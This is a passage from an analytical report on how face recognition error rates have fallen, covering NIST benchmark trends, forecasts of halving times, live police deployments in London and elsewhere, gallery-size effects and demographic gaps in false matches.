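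Brendan Klare, who works for the face recognition developer ROC, gave a more sceptical account of the trend at a NIST conference. In his slides, *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025), he compared the ten best verification algorithms from the previous three years with the ten best older ones. He found almost no improvement on mugshots, but errors had fallen by a factor of about 1.5 on visa and border photographs and more than threefold on faces turned more than 45 degrees from the camera. Klare described vendors' errors as falling exponentially from 2017 to 2022 and only linearly from 2023. This fits with the Federation's threefold fall if most of that gain came before 2022.

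### Turning the record into a halving time

With a constant halving time of h years, an error rate of e₀ at time t₀ should by time t have fallen to

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(−(t − t₀)/h).

Two measurements are enough to find h. If the rate fell from e₀ to e₁ between t₀ and t₁, then

h = (t₁ − t₀) / log₂(e₀/e₁).

Mugshot identification errors fell fivefold from 2020 to 2025. That is log₂ 5, or 2.32, halvings in five years, or one about every 2.2 years. Verification errors fell threefold, which is 1.58 halvings, or one about every 3.2 years. Halving times calculated the same way for the rest of the record vary widely.

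| Test | Period | Fall in misses | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, FERET portraits | 1993–1997 | 79% to 54% | 7.3 years |
| Verification, visa photographs | 2002–2010 | 20% to 0.3% | 1.3 years |
| Identification, mugshots, right person first | 2013–2018 | 4.1% to 0.23% | 1.1 years |
| Identification, mugshots, FPIR of 0.1% | 2013–2018 | 9.7% to 1.6% | 1.8 years |
| Identification, mugshots, with a threshold | 2020–2025 | Fivefold | 2.2 years |
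| Verification, good frontal photographs | 2020–2025 | Threefold | 3.2 years |

The two rows for 2013 to 2018 come from the same test on the same photographs and differ only in whether a match threshold applies. Over ten years, errors would fall about 545-fold at the faster rate, halving every 1.1 years, and 47-fold at the slower one, halving every 1.8 years.

The Federation's rule of thumb, that error rates halve every two years, describes the long run fairly well, but they rarely fell at that pace in any given period.

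### A forecast made in 2010

In the spring of 2010, there was only one measurement of how often the best software failed to rank the right person first in a search of 1.6 million mugshots, the 7.7% from NIST's new test. Anyone who wanted to predict future failure rates would have had to use a halving time from verification.

A forecaster could reasonably have chosen either of two halving times. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all five milestones from 1993 to 2010, using the visa photograph result for 2006, gives 2.1 years. The visa photographs alone give 1.3 years. A careful forecaster would probably have preferred the visa photographs, because they were the only images NIST had kept constant through the three most recent rounds.

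| Date | Forecast, halving every 2.1 years | Forecast, halving every 1.3 years | Best measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | 2.4% | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| June 2018 | 0.55% | 0.11% | 0.23% |
| Early 2025 | 0.05% | 0.003% | About 0.05%, with a threshold |
| 2026 | 0.04% | 0.002% | – |

The slower trend predicted fairly well. It was too optimistic in 2013 and too pessimistic in 2018, by a factor of about two each time, and it almost exactly matched the figure for 2025. That match is partly luck. The 2025 figure includes a threshold, so it counts some searches as misses even though the correct person ranked first, and NIST's main mugshot set since 2018 has been harder than the one it used in 2010. Without those differences, the measured rate would probably have been somewhat lower.

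The faster trend was based on better evidence, but its projection for 2025 was wrong by a factor of about twenty. A forecaster could not have determined from the 2010 data which trend to choose.

These errors look smaller when converted to dates. If a legislature had promised in 2010 to allow police searches once the best software missed no more than 0.1% of searches on this test, the forecasts would have put that date in 2018 or 2023. Interpolating between the 2018 and 2025 measurements puts it around 2022. The forecasts would have been useful, because they gave a five-year window that contained the right date.

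The same forecast made in 2014 would have been far worse. By then NIST had reported slow progress since 2010, with the miss rate falling 30% in three and a half years, which implies a halving time of 6.8 years. Extending that trend from 4.1% gives a miss rate of about 2.5% in 2018, eleven times the 0.23% that Microsoft's algorithm achieved. At that pace, the best software would have reached 0.23% in about 2042. The newer data made the forecast worse because they came from the last years of a method that developers were about to abandon.

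The verification forecast is harder to score because NIST changed the false match rate at which it reports miss rates. Starting from a miss rate of 0.3% in 2010, the slower trend predicts 0.0015% in 2026 at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. The Federation gives a miss rate of 0.2% for the best mugshot algorithm as of March 2026, but at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000. Because the false match rates differ, the ratio of the two miss rates doesn't measure how good the forecast was.

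In 2010 the best software missed 0.3% of matching pairs and wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 strangers. In 2026 it missed 0.2% and wrongly accepted 1 in a million. With misses roughly constant, false matches fell about a thousandfold in sixteen years, halving about every 1.6 years. This is only a rough estimate because the photographs differ, but it is useful because nearly all of NIST's headline series track misses instead.

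### A forecast made in 2019

When San Francisco voted in May 2019, a forecaster had the 2018 results and could calculate the trend over the previous five years. The share of searches that failed to rank the right person first was halving every 1.1 years, so extrapolating from 0.23% in June 2018 gives 0.003% by early 2025. The miss rate at an FPIR of 0.1% was halving every 1.8 years, so extrapolating from 1.6% over the same period gives 0.12%.

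The measured figure of 0.05% for early 2025 used an FPIR of 0.3%, which allows three times as many false matches and therefore fewer misses. Given that difference, the forecast with a threshold was roughly right and perhaps a little pessimistic. The forecast from first places looks far too optimistic, since it implies one miss in about 30,000 searches.

For verification, August 2020, two months after Boston's vote, is a good starting point. Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report* reported that the best algorithms then missed 0.25% to 0.35% of pairs, at false match rates of 1 in 100,000 for mugshots and one in a million for visa photographs. If that miss rate had halved every two years, it would have been 0.04% to 0.05% by March 2026. The Federation's figure for that month is 0.2% on mugshots, at a false match rate ten times stricter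 than in the 2020 mugshot test. The stricter setting explains some of the gap, but Klare's finding that mugshot results barely moved between 2022 and 2025 suggests it doesn't explain all of it.

NIST expected further gains but did not predict their rate. It said the next round of tests might show whether improvement was moving into "a more evolutionary phase", as Identity Week's *NIST evaluates face recognition identification algorithms* reported. That caution was sensible, because the previous five years had brought the fastest gains in the identification record, after a change of method that developers could make only once.

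### When the errors left are not the software's

An exponential trend assumes that errors can keep falling towards zero, but a test can't show this if some of its photographs are mislabelled. If a clerk has filed a photograph under the wrong name, an algorithm that correctly reports two different people is marked as having missed a match.

By 2018 such mistakes already mattered. Grother and colleagues tested Microsoft's algorithm on searches of 12 million people, using all of each person's earlier photographs, and found that it left the right person out of the top fifty in only 0.06% of searches. They judged the best miss rates to be close to the rate of clerical mislabelling. They also gave a corrected figure of 0.27% for the 0.45% miss rate in the table above, so faults in the data may have accounted for two-fifths of the measured misses.

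Mislabelling can also distort the count of false matches. In the older mugshot set, a few people appeared under more than one identity. When software correctly matched one of these people's photos across identities, the scoring counted it as a false match.

NIST (2021) removed images that did not belong in the mugshot test, including profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on the wall behind the person. This lowered the miss rate of every algorithm, so comparing editions from before and after the change would overstate the developers' progress.

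Klare suggested that if all the best algorithms give the same "wrong" answer about a pair of photographs, the label may be wrong. He proposed that NIST study the remaining failures and publish what it finds.

Some of the remaining errors are real, but better software may not fix them. Grother and colleagues tested five leading algorithms on twins, and all five failed to distinguish identical twins or same-sex fraternal twins. Klare thought that algorithms might never separate identical twins and that agencies would need other records to tell them apart. Ageing also causes errors. The best algorithm in 2018 missed 0.32% of people when the photographs were two years apart and 1.6% when they were eighteen years apart, so the measured error rate depends partly on how old the gallery photographs are.

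When error rates approach the lowest a test can measure, testers can make the test harder. Klare proposed measuring misses at false match rates of 1 in 10 million or 1 in 100 million, because the current settings no longer clearly separate the best algorithms. Measuring rates that low requires enormous numbers of comparisons. In 2006 the smaller experiments had about 750,000 different-person pairs, so a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 would have produced only about seven false matches. Phillips and colleagues therefore used 1 in 1,000.

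Stricter settings keep a benchmark useful to buyers comparing products, but they make it a poor guide to when an objection will be resolved. Each change starts a new series with a higher error rate, and a legislature that had written the old setting into a rule would find that NIST no longer reported it. By 2025 face recognition was also improving at different rates on different kinds of photograph. Klare's threefold gain on turned faces implies that the error rate was halving in under two years, while his 1.5-fold gain on visa and border photographs implies about five, and his mugshot series had practically stopped improving.

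### The best software and everyone else's

Every trend line so far follows the best algorithm in each round, which is the right measure of what the technology can do. Police forces and shops, however, use whatever they bought, which may not be the best algorithm.

Companies choose whether to enter the tests, so a weak product can stay out of the record altogether. Grother and colleagues noted that several firms claiming to offer face recognition did not take part in 2018, and neither did most universities active in the field. The entries were prototypes from research laboratories, which may differ from what the same companies sell. Older entries also drop out of NIST's continuing verification report as new ones replace them, because the report lists only two algorithms per developer (NIST, 2020).

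The number of entrants also affects the record. Eight organisations entered the identification test in 2010, and 45 developers entered in 2018. The best of 45 will usually beat the best of eight, even if the typical product is no better. The typical product did improve, since 28 developers beat the 2013 record, but some of the improvement in the best score probably came from the larger number of entrants.

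Among the 2018 entrants, error rates in a given test ranged from a few tenths of one percent to more than 50%. Grother and colleagues told buyers to check whether their installed software was older than the prototypes in the test, and to ask their suppliers for the latest version. A police force that had bought the best algorithm of 2013 and never updated it would still have missed matches in 4.1% of mugshot searches in 2018, eighteen times the rate of the best new algorithm.

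## Why a benchmark score does not give the error rate on the street

A police force that bought the best algorithm in NIST's tests and kept it up to date would still not get NIST's error rate. Its photographs would be worse than NIST's mugshots, its gallery would probably be a different size, and the police would not be looking for most of the people its cameras scanned. Any of these differences can change the error rate by a factor of ten or more, and a forecaster cannot infer any of them from a benchmark trend.

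### Worse photographs

Even a photograph taken at a kiosk can be much harder to match than a mugshot, partly because the viewpoint changes. The Federation of American Scientists found that the best mugshot algorithm in NIST's results missed about one person in 30, instead of one in 500, when it compared kiosk photographs with visa photographs. The Federation puts the increase at about 18 times and calls it fairly typical.

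A factor of 18 is a little over four halvings, so if errors halve every two years, kiosk results are more than eight years behind mugshot results. The lag is hard to allow for because errors fall at different rates on different kinds of image.

The best evidence on recognizing moving people comes from NIST's video tests in 2015 and 2024. Hom and colleagues give the lowest miss rate in each year on six sets of footage, with the same gallery and the same limit on false positives. The last column applies the halving-time formula from the previous section to those nine years.

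| Scene | Gallery | Best in 2015 | Best in 2024 | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luggage area, two webcams | 4,800 | 45% | 0% | Under 1.4 years |
| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% | 1.9 years |
| Boarding gate, one webcam | 48,000 | 9% | 0% | Under 2.2 years |
| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% | 3.0 years |
| Station-style concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% | 3.2 years |
| Television journalism | 935 | 62% | 20% | 5.5 years |

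The two zeros are rounded, so they give only an upper limit on the halving time. Also, only 50 people walked through the concourse and 80 through the public space, so a few hard-to-recognize faces could change the results in those rows.

A forecaster in 2015 might have applied the pace of the mugshot tests, where misses at a strict threshold halved every 1.8 years between 2013 and 2018. Over nine years, that pace gives five halvings, or a 32-fold fall. The forecast miss rate for the public space would have been 0.8%, which is close to the measured rate. For the concourse it would have been 1.1% against a measured 5%, and for television footage 1.9% against a measured 20%. Hom and colleagues explain that the television clips show celebrities whose heads are often turned well away from the camera, and that the gallery photographs are also uncontrolled. Police often have to work with faces at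 similar angles.

A new part of the 2024 test used long-lens images of cooperative people standing far from the camera, some of them distorted by turbulent air. Recognition was possible at 300 metres even in strong turbulence, but accuracy dropped sharply at 650 metres and beyond.

The effects of blur, angle and lighting are hard to separate in NIST's footage because they change together from scene to scene. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) changed such properties one at a time. They generated 50,000 artificial faces, drew a gallery of 167 from them, and searched it with 167 probes, 83 of which had a counterpart in the gallery. Before each search they altered the probe's contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose or resolution by a set amount. They repeated the experiment 256 times with ArcFace, a strong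 open-source algorithm, at the threshold its developers recommend.

Misses rose as the images got worse, especially with blur and low resolution. False positives mostly fell, and were most common when the images were close to their original quality. This is probably because damage to an image lowers its similarity to everyone, including strangers, so fewer strangers pass the threshold. Low contrast and excessive brightness were exceptions that could produce many false positives. The highest false positive rate was about one-twentieth of the highest miss rate.

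The error rates in this experiment are not a good estimate of those in police work. A gallery of 167 is tiny, artificial faces may vary less than real ones, and real camera stills are usually dark, blurred and badly angled at once. The direction of the effects is more believable than their size.

The drop in false positives also depends on a threshold. An investigative search has none, so the software returns a ranked list however low the scores are. A blurred probe image pushes the right person down that list and a stranger up, so the same blur that causes a missed alert in live use can put a wrong name at the top of the detective's list.

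In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that some users of retrospective facial recognition had uploaded blurred images and images containing several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage. The inspectors found that these images made reliable matches less likely. Nobody can measure how much less likely, because an investigator who searches a still from a robbery doesn't know beforehand who the person in it is.

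### Larger galleries

Verification scores look best when NIST quotes them at a very low false match rate, such as one in a million. But a search makes one comparison for every person in the gallery, so even that rate can produce false matches when the gallery is large.

If those comparisons are independent, the formula from the start of the report gives the size of the effect:

FPIR ≈ 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

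With a gallery of 1.6 million, the size NIST uses in its mugshot tests, and a false match rate of one in a million, the chance that a search for someone who isn't in the gallery returns at least one false match is 1 − 0.999999^1,600,000, or about 80%.

The formula assumes that the N comparisons are independent, which is false because they all share the same probe. Suppose that 1% of people have faces ordinary enough to falsely match one stranger in 10,000, and that everyone else almost never matches anybody. The average false match rate is still one in a million, but a search of 1.6 million now returns a false match for nearly all of that 1% and almost none of the rest, so FPIR is about 1% rather than the formula's 80%. Uneven risk of this kind always lowers FPIR for a given average, so the formula overestimates it. The formula can also underestimate FPIR if the average came from random pairs.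 Men look more like other men than like women, and a gallery made up mostly of young men will contain more lookalikes for a young male suspect than a random one.

Tests of actual searches produced false positive rates far below 80%. Under the independence assumption, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.3% in the early 2025 mugshot test would require a false match rate of about one in 530 million. So the right benchmark for a police search is an identification test on a gallery the size of the one the police will use, rather than a verification score, however good.

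Some galleries are now much larger than any in the tests. Clearview AI, which sells face searches to American police, claims to hold more than 70 billion images. The formula applies only loosely to its searches, because many of the images must show the same people and users look through the candidates themselves. But holding FPIR at 0.3% across 70 billion independent comparisons would need a false match rate of about one in 23 trillion. NIST's demographic tests use a little over a billion pairs of images of different people, too few to measure such a rate.

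The increase from 1.6 million images to 70 billion is 44,000-fold, or about 15 doublings. By the previous section's rough estimate, false match rates halved every 1.6 years between 2010 and 2026. At that pace, bringing FPIR back to its level before the gallery grew would take about 25 years.

### The ACLU's test of Amazon's software

Face recognition software can match people wrongly when nobody adjusts its threshold to the gallery it searches. In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots, and the software wrongly matched 28 of the members.

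According to the Federation of American Scientists, the ACLU had left Rekognition at its default threshold of 80%. Amazon said that 80% suited tasks such as finding celebrities on social media, and that its documentation recommended 99% for uses like law enforcement. It added that the make-up of the ACLU's gallery might explain why so many of the false matches were people of colour. The ACLU replied that a product that was inaccurate at its default setting and came with little guidance was dangerous in itself.

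The 28 false matches amount to an FPIR of 5.2%. By the formula, that implies a false match rate of about one in 465,000, which would have looked respectable in a verification test. At the same setting with a gallery of 1.6 million, the software would have returned at least one false match in about 97% of searches for people who weren't in the gallery.

Amazon was right that the test did not measure what a careful police force would get, but the ACLU's point matters more for forecasting field errors. The threshold in use is whatever the buyer sets or leaves at the default, and a benchmark trend cannot predict that. An untrained user is also unlikely to question a threshold of 80%, because it is easy to mistake 80% similarity for an 80% chance that the match is correct.

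### How many wanted people walk past

London's live cameras use a threshold strict enough to avoid the gallery problem almost completely. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment from 6 January to 16 October. The watchlist usually held between 17,000 and 19,000 people, and the minimum threshold was 0.64 throughout. On 28 February, 41,392 faces passed the cameras in Croydon. At a false match rate of one in a million, the formula gives about 700 false alerts that day. The force recorded 23 alerts, of which 21 were confirmed as correct, two were unconfirmed and none were false.

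The rows for the whole period add up to about 4.65 million faces and 2,880 alerts. Officers confirmed 17 of the alerts as false, which is 3.7 per million faces and 0.6% of alerts. These totals are approximate because "faces seen" is an estimate that counts a person twice if she walks past twice, and because the record contains errors. On 1 October, for example, the force recorded one false alert among 12,308 faces as a rate of 0.00008%, when it was 0.008%.

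The British Transport Police, who police the railways, began a similar pilot in February 2026. The force uses NEC's NeoFace M40, the algorithm that the Met and South Wales Police paid the National Physical Laboratory to test (British Transport Police). In June, Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reported that the pilot had scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reported that by the end of September the count had passed 500,000 faces, still with only that one false match.

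| Deployment | Faces | False alerts | False alerts per million faces | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, January to October 2026 | About 4.65 million | 17 | 3.7 | About 2,860 other alerts |
| Met, fixed cameras in Croydon | Over 470,000 | 1 | 2.1 | An arrest every 35 minutes |
| British Transport Police, from February 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | 2.0 | None |
| Western Australia Police, five months of 2026 | 1,380,882 | 9 | 6.5 | 122 arrests |

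The Croydon figures come from the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* and probably overlap with the force's 2026 record, but Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reports that the Met had not released the full evaluation. If the figures are right, Croydon and the railway make an unusually clean comparison. About half a million people walked past each set of cameras, and each set produced one false alert. The Croydon cameras also produced many correct alerts, while the railway cameras produced none.

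The difference follows from a piece of arithmetic that applies to any search for something rare. Let p be the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, h the share of those people whom the system flags, and f the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. Then the share of alerts that are correct is

p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f).

Benchmarks measure h and f but cannot measure p, which depends on whom the police put on the list and where they park the van. The next table keeps f at the Met's 3.7 per million and changes only the number of correct alerts from the crowd.

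| Correct alerts per million passers-by | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|
| 600 (roughly the Met in 2026) | 99% |
| 60 | 94% |
| 6 | 62% |
| 0.6 | 14% |

The same software at the same setting can therefore be right 99 times in 100 or wrong six times in seven.

At the Met's 2026 rates, half a million faces would have produced about two false alerts and about 310 other alerts. The railway's single false alert is consistent with the first figure, though a rate based on one event is very uncertain. That rate fell by a third between June and September only because more people walked past without another alert. But the railway had none of the other alerts, and chance cannot explain that when about 310 were expected.

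The software might have missed wanted people on station concourses, where recognition is harder than on pavements. But NIST's lowest miss rate for a concourse was 5%, and even a rate of 50% would have left about 150 alerts. The railway force's watchlist is a more likely explanation. Transport for London (2026) describes it as linked to serious and high-harm offences such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault. Like the Met's list, it includes people under court orders with conditions, but the focus on serious offences may make it much shorter. The Met has used its vans close to two of the stations in the railway pilot, at King's Cross on 15 April and London Bridge on 1 July. The two deployments scanned about 54,000 faces and produced 16 alerts, only one of them false. So people wanted by the Met were passing near those stations, and the railway force was probably not looking for most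 of them.

Location also affects how many alerts a system raises. According to the *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026), Greater Manchester Police used much the same watchlist, of about 9,200 people, in the city centre and at the airport. On 5 January the city-centre cameras scanned 7,397 faces and raised eight alerts. On 14 January the airport cameras scanned 12,113 faces and raised two, and the next day they raised none. Fraser Sampson, a specialist in biometrics and surveillance cameras, made the same point about the railway trial. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (2026), which relayed the Guardian's report, he said that the place, the time of day, the make-up of the watchlist and the chance that particular people would turn up all had to be right.

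The trial's 18 deployments cost £320,786. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes live facial recognition, called the June figures "laughable" and objected to identity checks on innocent commuters. That complaint was not about software errors, so a more accurate algorithm would not have answered it. British Transport Police had meanwhile extended the trial to November and to Underground stations (*BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*).

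### Two honest error rates

Police forces usually divide false alerts by the number of faces scanned, while their critics often prefer to divide by the number of alerts. The two rates can differ greatly. In a Western Australian trial, police reported nine incorrect alerts among 1.38 million faces, an error rate of 0.00065%, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026). Civil Liberties Australia disputed how police calculated this rate. Police also reported 122 arrests, 146 encounters with registered sex offenders and ten people located for welfare checks. If each of those 278 results came from a separate correct alert, about 3% of alerts were wrong, nearly 5,000 times the police figure.

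Both error rates are valid, but they are useful to different people. Someone deciding whether to walk down a street with cameras wants the rate per face, which is her chance of being wrongly stopped. An officer who has just received an alert needs the rate per alert, which is the chance that he is approaching the wrong person. The railway pilot has a lower error rate per face than the Met, but its error rate per alert is 100%.

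A legislator writing a performance target would have to choose between them and set the number carefully. The Home Office tried live facial recognition for immigration enforcement at the Welsh port of Holyhead in November 2025, with a target of 0.1% for false alerts. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports that the system scanned about 7,500 faces and raised no false alerts. If the target was a rate per face, it would have permitted seven or eight. Over the Met's 4.65 million faces, the same target would have permitted about 4,650 false alerts, whereas the force recorded 17. The Holyhead result is also weak evidence of a lower rate than the Met's, since at the Met's rate one would expect no false alerts among so few faces.

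### How far live errors fell

In an early British trial, South Wales Police used live facial recognition at the Champions League final in Cardiff in June 2017. By the force's own figures, 2,297 of the 2,470 alerts (93%) were wrong. The force blamed poor watchlist photographs from other organisations, including European football's governing body.

The Met first tried the technology at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and began using it operationally in 2020. The South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* calculates from the force's deployment records that 87.5% of alerts were false in 2020 and 0.56% in 2025. Taken at face value, the false share halved about every eight months, faster than the miss rate did in any of NIST's long-running tests. A forecaster relying on the benchmark trend in 2020 would have been too pessimistic about live cameras in London.

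Better software probably explains only part of that fall. The 2020 figure matches seven false alerts out of eight, so it may be based on only a few alerts. A stricter threshold reduces false alerts without any change to the algorithm, and by 2026 the force was using 0.64 everywhere. Sending vans to places where many wanted people live or shop raises the number of correct alerts, which lowers the false share even if the number of mistakes stays the same. The published shares don't show how much each cause contributed. Whatever the causes, the objection that live facial recognition is nearly always wrong was sound in Cardiff in 2017, but it does not fit the current results in Croydon.

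The rate of false alerts per face scanned has not fallen since 2024. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025. That is a little over three per million, and the rate in the 2026 record is 3.7, but with so few false alerts the difference could easily be chance. The number of false alerts rose from ten in that year to 17 in nine and a half months because the force scanned many more people. The Federation of American Scientists warned of this effect, in which agencies use a more accurate system more widely and so make more mistakes.

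The consequences of a false alert vary. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that of the ten people falsely flagged in the 2024–25 figures, eight of whom were Black, officers did not stop four and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes. But after the Met's cameras misidentified Shaun Thompson in February 2024, the South West Londoner reports, officers held him for 30 minutes and demanded his fingerprints after he had shown several identity documents.

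None of these records include misses. If a wanted man walks past a camera and the software fails to flag him, no officer knows, and the Met's spreadsheet has no column for misses. To count them, a force would have to put volunteers on the watchlist, send them through the crowd and see how many the software flagged. NIST's best-known trends track misses at a fixed false match rate, while police forces report false alerts at a fixed threshold. A forecaster who correctly extended the NIST trend would therefore have predicted a quantity that the forces do not publish.

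## Whether unequal errors shrank as average errors fell

Every error rate in the accuracy record is an average over the people in the photographs. Boston's council objected mainly to errors that affected Black and Asian American residents more, and that objection could remain even if the average error rate halved every two years. Two studies shaped the argument, one from the year before San Francisco's ban and one from seven months after it.

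### Gender Shades and NIST's 2019 study

For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final rating of each person's skin type on a six-point scale. Buolamwini and Gebru then had three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, label each face male or female.

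The programs were wrong about 6% to 12% of the time overall. For darker-skinned women, the error rates were 20.8% (Microsoft), 34.5% (Face++) and 34.7% (IBM), where random guessing would be wrong half the time. For lighter-skinned men, no program's error rate exceeded 0.8%. The portraits were well lit and mostly frontal, so poor photography doesn't explain much of the difference.

Buolamwini and Gebru's "Gender Shades" tested gender classification and left identification and verification to future work. The Federation of American Scientists says that Microsoft rebalanced its training data and quickly improved its results on Black women. This narrowed the best-known gap in the debate, at least for one company, but that gap was in gender classification rather than face recognition.

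*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) measured the equivalent effects in matching by running 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were American mugshots, visa photographs, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, and lower-quality pictures from border crossings.

Miss rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, and which groups were missed more often depended on the photographs. On mugshots, Black people had the lowest miss rates. On the border pictures, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher miss rates. Grother and colleagues attributed the reversal to image quality, since American police take mugshots with a standard set-up designed to work across races.

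False match rates differed far more between groups, often by a factor of 10 to over 100, and the moratorium's sponsors took their figure from this finding. On the application photographs, the rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women's rates were two to five times men's, and rates were also higher for the oldest and youngest people. Some algorithms from China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that part of the gap comes from whose photographs a developer trains on.

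Idemia, NEC, Toshiba and a few others, however, had submitted identification algorithms with no detectable difference in false positive rates between groups. So on good photographs, some products satisfied a strict version of Boston's objection six months before the city voted.

According to the 2019 study, developers who enter NIST's tests mainly want to cut misses across the board, so companies could do well on the headline trend without making errors more equal across groups. The study also reported that nobody had formally specified how large a demographic gap was tolerable in any use of biometrics. Without a target level to put into the halving formula, forecasters could not use it to date the end of this objection.

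### Absolute and relative gaps

The Federation distinguishes the absolute gap between two error rates (the larger minus the smaller) from the relative gap (the larger divided by the smaller). If false match rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 both fall tenfold, as in the earlier example, the absolute gap shrinks tenfold while the relative gap stays at 100.

The number of people harmed depends on the absolute gap in error rates between groups. If a system errs once in a billion searches for one group and twice in a billion for another, the difference hardly matters. But the Federation argues that a large relative gap on good photographs may predict an equal or larger relative gap on bad photographs, where errors are common enough to hurt people. Even when a system becomes more accurate, wider use can keep the number of people harmed from falling.

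### Why progress does not reach false matches by itself

The example of a tenfold fall omits that the new version's error rates depend on where the owner sets the match threshold. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the agency's running table of group differences in verification, sets each algorithm's threshold so that its overall false match rate is 0.00003, or about one in 33,000. A better algorithm in that table has fewer misses, but its overall false match rate stays the same and the gap between groups need not narrow.

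A developer can narrow the gap between groups by building an algorithm that separates strangers equally well in every group, or a system's owner can narrow it by raising the match threshold and accepting more misses. As algorithms improve, raising the threshold causes fewer additional misses. An owner who had used all the accuracy gains from 2010 to 2026 to set a stricter threshold would have cut false matches about a thousandfold without missing more people.

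A stricter threshold can shrink the absolute gap in false match rates between groups while widening the relative gap. According to NIST, these gaps arise when one group's similarity scores are shifted relative to another's. Suppose the scores between strangers follow the same bell curve in two groups, but group B's curve sits 0.7 standard deviations higher. A threshold that accepts one pair of strangers in 1,000 from group A accepts about eight in 1,000 from group B. A stricter threshold that accepts one pair in 100,000 from group A accepts about 18 in 100,000 from group B. The absolute gap has fallen about 40-fold, but the relative gap has more than doubled. A critic and a police force could both describe that change accurately yet disagree about whether it was an improvement.

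Many studies understated the problem by, in effect, giving each group its own threshold. Grother and colleagues complained that most academic work did this by comparing groups at equal false match rates. Real systems almost never use separate thresholds because, as NIST explains, they usually can't adjust to the person in the probe image.

### The gaps in 2025 and 2026

Wide gaps remained in NIST's table of March 2025. The Federation calculates that, among the ten leading systems, West Africans had about 23 times as many false matches as Eastern Europeans. Women had 4.6 times as many as men, and people over 65 had 2.9 times as many as people aged 20 to 35. The top system's false match rate ranged from about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 to about one in 50 for West African women over 65, a ratio of 358. The three average gaps multiply to about 307, so a ratio of roughly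 that size should be expected between groups that differ in origin, sex and age.

In June 2026 Grother showed results for one algorithm on men aged 20 to 35, again with one threshold for everyone. It falsely matched about one pair in 24,000 among men born in Poland and one in 1,550 among men born in Ghana, a rate about 15 times as high.

Identification results vary even more between products. NIST's slides of December 2025 include one case in which East Asian women had about 200 times the false positive rate of Eastern European women, another in which West African women had 19 times the rate of Eastern European women, and a third in which no group had more than three times that rate. These ratios depend on the gallery, which held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. A search for an East Asian woman therefore had more images of other women from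 her own group to match falsely. If nearly all false matches fall within a person's own group, and the algorithm simply compares the probe with every image, dividing by group size changes the ratios of 200 and 19 to about 60 and 50. On those assumptions, the difference between the two original ratios came mostly from the makeup of the gallery. The same software would produce different ratios with a police gallery that had a different mix of people.

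There is good reason to be cautious about the extreme figures. NIST's data include few older West African women, so the estimate for them is noisy, and the ratio of that estimate to another noisy one is noisier still. Country of birth is only a proxy for race. Cameras and lighting also differ between countries, and the share of photographs that officials filed under the wrong name may differ too.

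Mislabelling probably can't explain the largest gaps, though. If ten people in a group of 1,000 each had a second file under another name, about ten of the roughly 500,000 pairs of files would show the same person. That is one in 50,000, which is enough to distort the lowest rates in NIST's table but far too low to produce a rate of one in 50.

Klare, ROC's chief scientist, told the Federation that in practice his company finds error rates differ by a factor of about 1.5 between racial groups. He has an interest in reporting a small gap, and the Federation doesn't say which photographs or which type of error the figure refers to. Still, ROC is one of the companies whose gap has narrowed in NIST's data, so the figure could be roughly right for its product but badly wrong for others.

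### Whether developers narrowed their gaps

Comparing 2019 with 2025 is risky because the headline error ratios cover different groups and different sets of algorithms. Comparing successive versions from the same company is more reliable. The Federation took the 20 best systems in NIST's table, which came from 12 companies, and followed the eight companies that had submitted at least four versions. For each company, it calculated whether three error ratios rose or fell over time: West African to Eastern European, female to male, and old to young.

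Toshiba, Idemia and ROC narrowed all three gaps. SenseTime, a Chinese company, widened its gaps, and the other four had mixed results. Some of the companies that improved did so substantially within two or three years. The method is crude, since a correlation with time measures how steady a change was, not how large, and eight successful companies aren't the whole market. But all eight had products in the leading group while average errors fell, and their gaps still moved in different directions. A forecaster could not have used the average trend to predict which way any one company's gaps would move.

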